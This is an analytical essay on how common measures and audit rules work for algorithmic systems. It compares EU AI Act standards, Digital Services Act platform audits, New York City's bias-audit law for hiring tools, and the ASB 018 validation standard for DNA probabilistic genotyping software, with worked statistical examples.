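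The technical obstacles are more serious. A standard test has to give similar results when different laboratories run it. Yet the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and a small change in the test data can sharply reduce its score. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as measurements that stay within stated limits, rather than as identical outputs. Providers would take a first measurement with fixed settings, then vary the settings as real use would and report the spread of results. The joint tests by government AI institutes suggest that this can work, since the American and Singaporean teams largely closed a gap between their mathematics scores after comparing their code.

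More time will not solve the problem of thresholds. The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that requires clear texts with no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that can verify compliance objectively. An assessor needs a threshold to verify objectively that a system is "appropriately" accurate, and no single threshold suits both of Marlow's tools. The drafters can only require providers to justify their own thresholds, or wait for somebody else to set them sector by sector.

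EN 18286, the first standard to be completed, fits this pattern because it covers how providers organise their work, not how well their systems perform. One case proves little, and it may have finished first for unrelated reasons. The accuracy and robustness standards will be better evidence. If they contain tests that two laboratories can run with matching results, common measures were only slow to arrive. If they only require each provider to choose and document a test, the EU will have a common method for high-risk AI, but buyers will still be unable to compare providers' accuracy figures.

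## The Digital Services Act: one audit duty for all large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an older EU law, gives some indication of how auditors might handle the AI Act's open-ended requirements. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Auditors check how a platform handles complaints, advertising and illegal content, as well as its recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees. Facebook, Wikipedia and the online clothes shop Zalando have the same duty.

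The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them. The first round of audits, published in late 2024, covered 17 platforms and two search engines. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Commission added the platforms Roblox and Reddit and designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The first audited period starts four months after a service learns of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

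### A common method with borrowed criteria

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules meant to make the audits comparable. A platform should not choose an auditor that also advises it on complying with the Act. It must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and algorithms. The auditor needs *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and uses a standard template for its report.

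For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why.

Auditors must test the platform's internal controls, meaning its own checks on whether it complies, and analyse the evidence on each obligation. They have to test the platform itself, including its algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks. Auditors must also decide whether the platform identified the risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures work, partly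 by comparing how it dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the countermeasures.

The rules are much looser about criteria. The DSA leaves many of its terms undefined, such as "timely" and "appropriate". Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the auditor should give a conclusion of "positive with comments". The auditor can therefore criticize a benchmark as too lenient but has no clear instruction to fail the platform for it.

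In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel reads the rules more strictly. He argues that auditors may use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA itself. His reading suits the purpose of an audit better, though the regulation's preamble partly supports the lenient reading.

The regulation also lets auditors choose which professional standard to use. The accounting firm BDO audited the social network X under ISAE 3000, according to BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*. ISAE 3000 is a general standard for work outside financial audit, so it contains no criteria for online platforms. It requires the auditor to check, before accepting the work, that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Readers of the report must also have access to the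 criteria.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria are reliable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent conclusions with them in similar circumstances, and neutral if they are free from bias. "Within 72 hours" is a reliable criterion, but "without undue delay" hardly is. However, a company that sets its own deadline has a reason to choose a generous one, so the more precise criterion may be less neutral. The standard gives auditors good grounds to ask for precise benchmarks, but they still have to judge whether those benchmarks are fair.

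### Definitions from the audited companies

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found that EY copied the DSA's wording as its criterion for each obligation and added "management's definition" where Meta had supplied one.

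Facebook defined timely handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers that surprisingly generous to offenders, but he found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

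Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared the audits of recommender systems. The DSA requires platforms to let users change how content is selected for them, through an option that is "directly and easily accessible". Platforms interpreted this phrase differently, and auditors used different methods to check whether a user's choice had any effect.

| Platform | Meaning of "directly and easily accessible" | Auditor's check on the effect of users' choices |
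|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Entry points that are intuitive, reliable and easy to find | Looked at Facebook's description of the system and at sample changes |
| Pinterest | First shown as a pop-up where the ranked content appears, and reachable with one click | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snap | Tools available to all users | Took a sample of systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
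| YouTube | None that Chapman reports; the auditor reviewed screenshots of the steps a user takes | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |

Snap's definition is the weakest, since an option six menus deep is still available to all users. YouTube's test is the best of the four because it checked whether users saw anything different. Chapman also counts Snap's test among the more thorough ones, but by his description it showed only that Snap had followed its own approval process.

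Chapman thinks an audit's value depends partly on which firm conducts it. Yet EY audited all four platforms, so these differences arose within one firm. Some may be justified because the platforms' systems differ, but it is hard to see why Pinterest's users should have one-click access if Snap's users do not need it. A shared definition would have removed that inconsistency.

A missing definition can also make an auditor overlook a fault. The DSA requires these platforms to offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that the option on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last. EY did not mention the problem. According to Holznagel, this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

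The first-round audits were weakest on the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel reasonably replies that these risks are the reason to test the algorithms.

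### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. The Commission had been investigating X on the same subject since December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from data separately but did not produce that assessment. FTI also criticised X for treating its policy of leaving more borderline posts up, but showing them to fewer people, only as a way to reduce risk. It expected X to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk.

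X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* shows some of the faults in FTI's own work. The firm left out obligations for which it had too little evidence, and did not attach the documents showing its expertise because it feared they would circulate too widely. It applied standards from ISACA, an association for auditors of information systems, and did not list ISAE 3000. It also wrote its own, rather vague definition of reasonable assurance "absent any other definition", although the delegated regulation had provided one six weeks before the audit began. According to Chapman, FTI had planned more tests of X's recommender systems but lacked the resources to run them.

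X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round of audits.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, this approach led to four disclaimers on systemic risk, for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

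BDO followed the guidance. Its report on X covered 75 obligations and gave no conclusion on the ten under investigation, including the main ones on systemic risk. X reported that it had not needed to apply another 14, such as the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so BDO examined only the design of X's processes for these. BDO's conclusions on the remaining 51 were all positive or positive with comments. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its public archive of advertisements, on which BDO had reached no conclusion.

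Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip an obligation under investigation. The delegated regulation makes tests compulsory where there is reasonable doubt. Outside signs of a problem are grounds for such doubt, and he counts an investigation among those signs. The auditors are right that they cannot see the Commission's file, but they could still report what they found in the evidence available to them, as FTI did, and warn that the Commission might know more. Otherwise, obligations could go unaudited for years. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that in early 2026 the Commission extended its proceedings on X's recommender systems and opened an investigation of X's chatbot, Grok.

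X may well have replaced a strict auditor with a more cautious one on purpose, but companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some EU audit rules require them to. The two firms' audits are not a controlled comparison, because the year and X's own conduct changed along with the auditor. X may also have been less compliant than other platforms when FTI examined it. BDO reached no conclusion on systemic risk, so it did not contradict FTI.

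Platforms usually keep an auditor that criticizes them. Of the 19 services in the first round, 17 kept their auditor for the second, although most had received a negative overall opinion. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI, has now found it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. A proper comparison of auditors would have two firms audit the same platform for the same period, without seeing each other's results.

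### Failing overall, passing on systemic risk

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of overall opinions were negative in the first round and 83 per cent in the second, which covered 23 services. Yet 72 per cent of conclusions on individual obligations were positive in the first round and 79 per cent in the second. Both results are possible because one failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion. A platform with a 2 per cent chance of failing each of 75 obligations would have a 78 per cent chance of a negative opinion, assuming the failures were independent. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one small lapse from one with many serious ones.

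Auditors did not apply even this simple rule consistently. In the second round, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's obligations, but it still gave X a negative overall opinion because it had not assessed ten of them. Facebook and Instagram also had many obligations under investigation, but their auditors gave no overall opinion. The regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion, so BDO's opinion appears to be wrongly labelled.

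KPMG's figures for the second round show how much the conclusions depended on the obligation.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
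| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to contest it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were willing to fail platforms over notices to users. They could check whether a platform had sent a notice and whether it explained how to contest the decision. An adequate assessment of risks to elections is much harder to define. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say that any particular launch should have triggered an assessment.

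If platforms were simply better at assessing risks than at sending notices, one would expect more conclusions without comments. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35, and thinks auditors and platforms need more guidance.

The auditors' best defence is that these duties were new and had no settled benchmarks. An auditor who decided how much disinformation is tolerable before an election would be making policy, and another auditor might decide differently. BDO warns in its report on X that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results. The lack of settled benchmarks is a fair reason for caution about systemic risk, but it does not excuse poor reporting of methods. KPMG found that some second-round reports still did not consistently state how the auditor had tested each obligation.

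KPMG, which carries out such audits, sees steady improvement. Negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent of the total between the two rounds, and none in the second round concerned recommender systems, although many platforms still gave too little detail on how these systems weigh different factors. The campaign group Liberties compared the risk assessments from both rounds and found no meaningful change in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and civic debate. Both may be right, because a company can document its process better without improving its analysis.

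### New guidelines, same audits

The third round of reports was due in late November 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December. This round gives an early indication of what happens when auditors use the same method with clearer criteria. The DSA requires platforms to protect minors with "appropriate and proportionate measures", and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what that means. Under the guidelines, platforms should not rely on users to state their own age, and should verify it where the content is high-risk. Access to minors' location, microphone and camera should be off by default.

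The guidelines are not binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* suggested that platforms could adopt them as benchmarks and explain any departure. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with the guidelines, whereas few did a year earlier.

Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its whole site. It argues that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this reasoning. FTI had also failed Pornhub the year before, so the guidelines probably weren't what determined the outcome. But a more cautious auditor can now cite the Commission's view instead of relying on its own.

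The common method has been useful even though its criteria are left open. It forced platforms to disclose benchmarks they had kept private, so regulators and campaigners can now argue about whether 72 hours is too long. But a positive conclusion can still mean different things at Pinterest and Snap. More rules for auditors would not change that, but the Commission could by defining the disputed terms, or by stating in guidelines or in its decision on X what an adequate assessment of systemic risk must contain.

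## New York City's hiring law: one measure for one goal

New York City's law on hiring software takes nearly the opposite approach from the DSA's. It prescribes what auditors must calculate but says little about how they should work. Because the law deals with one goal, fairness, in one use, a common measure should be more likely to work here than almost anywhere else.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate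 violation. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

Many hiring programs fall outside the law. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each. It does not apply if another employer gives the same tool's score and a single interview 50 per cent each, even though the tool has more influence there.

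The auditor's main task is arithmetic:

selection rate = people in a group whom the tool selects / people in that group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Auditors do these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

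The law sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no action in response to an audit's results. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency handles complaints under the city's anti-discrimination law.

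### Problems with the measure

In practice, people compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disadvantage that a practice causes for a group. The women's ratio in the example is exactly at the limit of 0.8, and selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

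The rule does not account for the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap of ten or more selections by chance about one time in six. With 10,000 of each, selection rates of 50 and 41 per cent could hardly be due to chance, yet their ratio of 0.82 looks acceptable. The rule also leaves out rejection rates. A tool that selects 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women also has a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects women ten times as often as men.

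For scoring tools, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers might interview 15 men and 5 women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to measure disparities at every point in the range of scores. A short amendment could require that, or at least a ratio at the employer's actual cut-off.

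Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has campaigned for stronger audits, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.8; by Gerchick and colleagues' count, 96 per cent of its 386 ratios did. The two findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. The city's categories produce 23 of them: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 4 per cent chance of being low,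 independently of the others, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

This is a good reason not to turn the four-fifths rule into a pass mark for every group in every audit. Many tools would fail because of a handful of applicants. In the "culture fit" illustration, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been about 0.67.

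The rule uses the wrong test for leaving small groups out of the impact ratios. Auditors may exclude a group if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The illustration covers 168 people, so a group of four makes up 2.4 per cent and has to stay in. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is more than enough for a reliable ratio. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum share, and a confidence interval, which Bisconti and Galisai recommend for the EU's standards, would be better still.

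Even the formula was ambiguous. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. According to Gerchick and colleagues, this was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of group A, 40 per cent of group B and six of the ten people in group C. An auditor who considers C too small to be the comparison divides by A's rate and reports 0.8 for B and 1.2 for C. An auditor who includes C divides by C's rate and reports 0.67 for B. A sentence stating which groups may serve as the comparison would remove this inconsistency.

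### Problems with the audit rules

The rules on evidence are much looser than the formula. Auditors should normally use historical data from real applicants, but they may use test data if there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined that term, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of its source. About 16 per cent of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection relied on test data. Some of those audits used a random-number function to invent the applicants' scores. With enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Requiring the tool itself to process realistic applications would have excluded the random scores.

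Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool it from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. For example, a tool might select 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. Together, the employers select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1, although the first employer's ratio for women is 0.5. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but it doesn't have to disclose what share of the total that is. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Publishing each employer's results beside the pooled ones would solve this problem where the employer has enough applicants.

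Missing data is the hardest problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all of them belong to one group and work out the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have:

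s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Here n is the number of known applicants in the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the highest known selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

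Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90/150, or 0.6, if all of them were. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, where a ratio above 1 means women were selected at a higher rate than men. So although the reported ratio is 0.8, women could be at a large disadvantage or none at all. If some of the 50 are men, the men's rate changes too, and the full range is slightly wider, from 0.52 to 1.3.

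Across the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70 per cent of impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would then be women, and the range would be 0.64 to 1.04, which is still too wide to show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

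The law could be reworded to require auditors to publish such ranges, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They also want auditors to report selection rates for the unknown applicants, which might narrow the ranges. In this example it would hardly help, because the full range would still be 0.53 to 1.3 if the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. The city does not let auditors infer people's race or sex. Allowing this would supply the missing data but introduce errors, so better wording would show the uncertainty without removing much of it.

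Some auditors and vendors drew confident conclusions anyway. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The city does not approve auditors. The rule bars people from auditing a tool if they helped build or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but it does not require auditors to know statistics.

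### Problems with enforcement

Even a perfect measure is of little use if employers do not publish the results. In the law's first months, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, since an employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool did not meet the definition. An outsider could not tell which. The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that nobody can show whether the employer complies.

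Employers also had a reason not to publish audits with low ratios, which could help start a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit can cost much more. Some of the worst results may therefore be missing from both collections of audits.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for catching violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to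 complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both offices applied the same law, so its wording alone does not explain the difference. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the relevant expertise. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully.

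The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt predict stricter enforcement, a prediction that suits their employer, DCI Consulting. The firm sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

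The department has since gained more money, more staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change Local Law 144.

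The law could have been worded to rely less on calls, though better wording would not have redirected the ones that were lost. Rejected applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score, so they rarely know there is anything to report. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that employers should have to register an audit with the department before using a tool, and that the department should publish all the audits in one place. A missing renewal would then be easy to spot. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had posted the new report over the old one. Registration would not catch an employer that wrongly decides its tool is outside the law, unless the law also covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it.

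### What the law leaves out

The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case about software that rejected all older applicants. Such software could have perfect impact ratios under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to cover age, disability and pregnancy as well. Age would be fairly easy to add if employers recorded it. Disability would be much harder, because many applicants do not disclose a disability and a single ratio would combine people with very different needs. Someone would have to examine the tests themselves to find barriers such as a video test that a blind applicant cannot use.

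The law also applies only late in the hiring process. It does not cover an employer's use of software to search a bank of CVs and invite people to apply, so the calculation leaves out anyone the software passes over.

The audit's biggest omission is whether the tool works. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that under civil rights law, any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, objects to the Trump administration's attack on the legal protection behind that standard. An impact ratio cannot show whether a tool meets it. A low ratio may come from a fair test of a skill that the job needs, and a high one may come from a tool that rejects the best candidates in every group. Choosing applicants by lottery would also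 produce ratios close to 1 in any large group, without measuring who could do the job. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal more, but where base rates differ, a tool generally cannot equalise both error rates and selection rates.

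## Probabilistic genotyping: an audit standard for one kind of software

New York City's hiring law has to work for every kind of job, and auditors disagree even about how to apply its formula. A standard that specialists write for one kind of software, in one kind of laboratory, ought to do better. One such standard, ASB 018, sets out how American forensic laboratories should test *probabilistic genotyping software*, which assesses how well a mixed DNA sample fits a suspect.

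Probabilistic genotyping software first appeared in an American courtroom in 2009, in a murder case, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. The two leading programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's developers announced in March 2025 that 91 laboratories in the United States and 29 elsewhere were using it, and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. A wrong result can help convict an innocent person or clear a guilty one, and jurors can hardly check the calculation themselves.

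### From a mixed sample to a number

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at places where people commonly carry different variants. Everybody has two variants at each place, one from each parent. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and the laboratory sees all their variants together without knowing which belong to whom. Some variants may be missing because the DNA is scarce or has decayed.

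An analyst gives the software the data from the sample, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the sample if the suspect contributed / probability of the sample if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a sample shows variants A, B, C and D at one place. The victim has A and B, and the suspect has C and D. If these two are the only contributors and no variants went missing, the sample was certain to show these four, so the first probability is 1. If an unknown person contributed instead of the suspect, that person must have C and D. If C accounts for 10 per cent of the variants in the population and D for 5 per cent, the probability that a person has both is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, because either variant could come from either parent. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01 = 100.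 A second, independent place with the same figures would raise the ratio to 100 × 100 = 10,000.

This does not mean the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. If, before the test, 10,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to be its source, the odds after the test are only even.

The result also depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. Suppose the analyst counts three instead of two, and A accounts for 20 per cent of variants and B for 15 per cent.

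| | Two contributors | Three contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the suspect contributed | 1 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Probability if the suspect did not | 0.01 | 0.5⁴ − 0.4⁴ − 0.45⁴ + 0.35⁴ = 0.0109 |
| Likelihood ratio at one place | 100 | 23 |
| Likelihood ratio at two such places | 10,000 | 526 |

With three contributors, the probability that both of the extra person's variants are among the four is 0.25, because those four make up half of all variants. The probability that two unknown people have only these four variants, and have both C and D between them, is 0.0109.

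Real programs also use the strength of each variant's signal and allow for missing variants. They rely partly on random numbers, so two runs on the same data give slightly different ratios. A false positive is a ratio that points to somebody who did not contribute DNA. This is more likely when a relative did contribute, since relatives share variants. For example, a man may get a high ratio because his brother left the DNA.

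### Written for laboratories, used in court

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board published ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, in 2020. The board's DNA committee started from a 2016 draft, *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, by OSAC, a group of forensic science committees at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard* reports that the views of forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers were considered in the process.

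The standard requires two rounds of tests, which it calls validation. The developer or another laboratory can do the first. Each laboratory must then do an *internal validation* before it uses the software in real cases. This has to address four qualities:

- accuracy: the software's ratio matches one calculated by hand or with another program
- sensitivity: the software supports the presence of people who did contribute
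- specificity: it supports the absence of people who did not
- precision: repeated runs on the same data give similar ratios

The laboratory must use samples of known composition that represent the cases it intends to analyse, including some with scarce or decayed DNA. It must also consider what happens when analysts overestimate or underestimate the number of contributors.

The board wrote all this for laboratories, and an annex has advice for the staff who plan and carry out the tests. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader, or an equivalent, approves the documents that show compliance. An internal validation is therefore an internal audit, although people outside the laboratory rely on it.

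Before a jury hears evidence from probabilistic genotyping software, a judge may have to decide whether it is reliable enough. In all federal courts and some state courts, one factor in that decision is whether standards exist. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites a 2023 case, *United States v. Anderson*, in which the court counted compliance with ASB 018 and another set of guidelines in favour of admitting the evidence. In two later federal cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's validation had established. According to AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, the main purpose of validation tests is to set that range.

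### Five audits that could all comply

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, analyses the five validation reports that the researchers found in a public repository. All five concern STRmix. Two come from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024). The researchers listed every relevant requirement containing the word "shall", gave each its most lenient reading and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. On that reading, all five reports could count as compliant. The researchers then worked out the standard's goals from its text and the factsheet, and compared the reports with those goals.

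| Intended outcome | What laboratories did | Wording that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| The audit tests the analyst and the software together | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors in their main tests of errors | The "system" is software, or software and hardware |
| The laboratory decides in advance what is acceptable | Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and called the performance "as expected", without having stated a limit | "Predetermined specifications" appear only in a definition |
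| The tests cover enough samples | To check precision, Maryland used one sample and New York used eight in 2021 | Studies must be "sufficient" |
| Failures lead to limits on use | Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" | The standard neither defines "limitations" nor requires a list of them |
| Outsiders can check the work | All five reports described the samples in their main tests of errors as "varying" in important respects | Making results usable by outsiders is "incumbent upon" laboratories, not something they "shall" do |

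The undefined terms matter most when something goes wrong. In its 2016 report, New York's laboratory described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Nobody could show otherwise, because the laboratory had not specified what would count as a failure. Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This is a useful precaution, but a false positive above 1,000 can still reach a jury.

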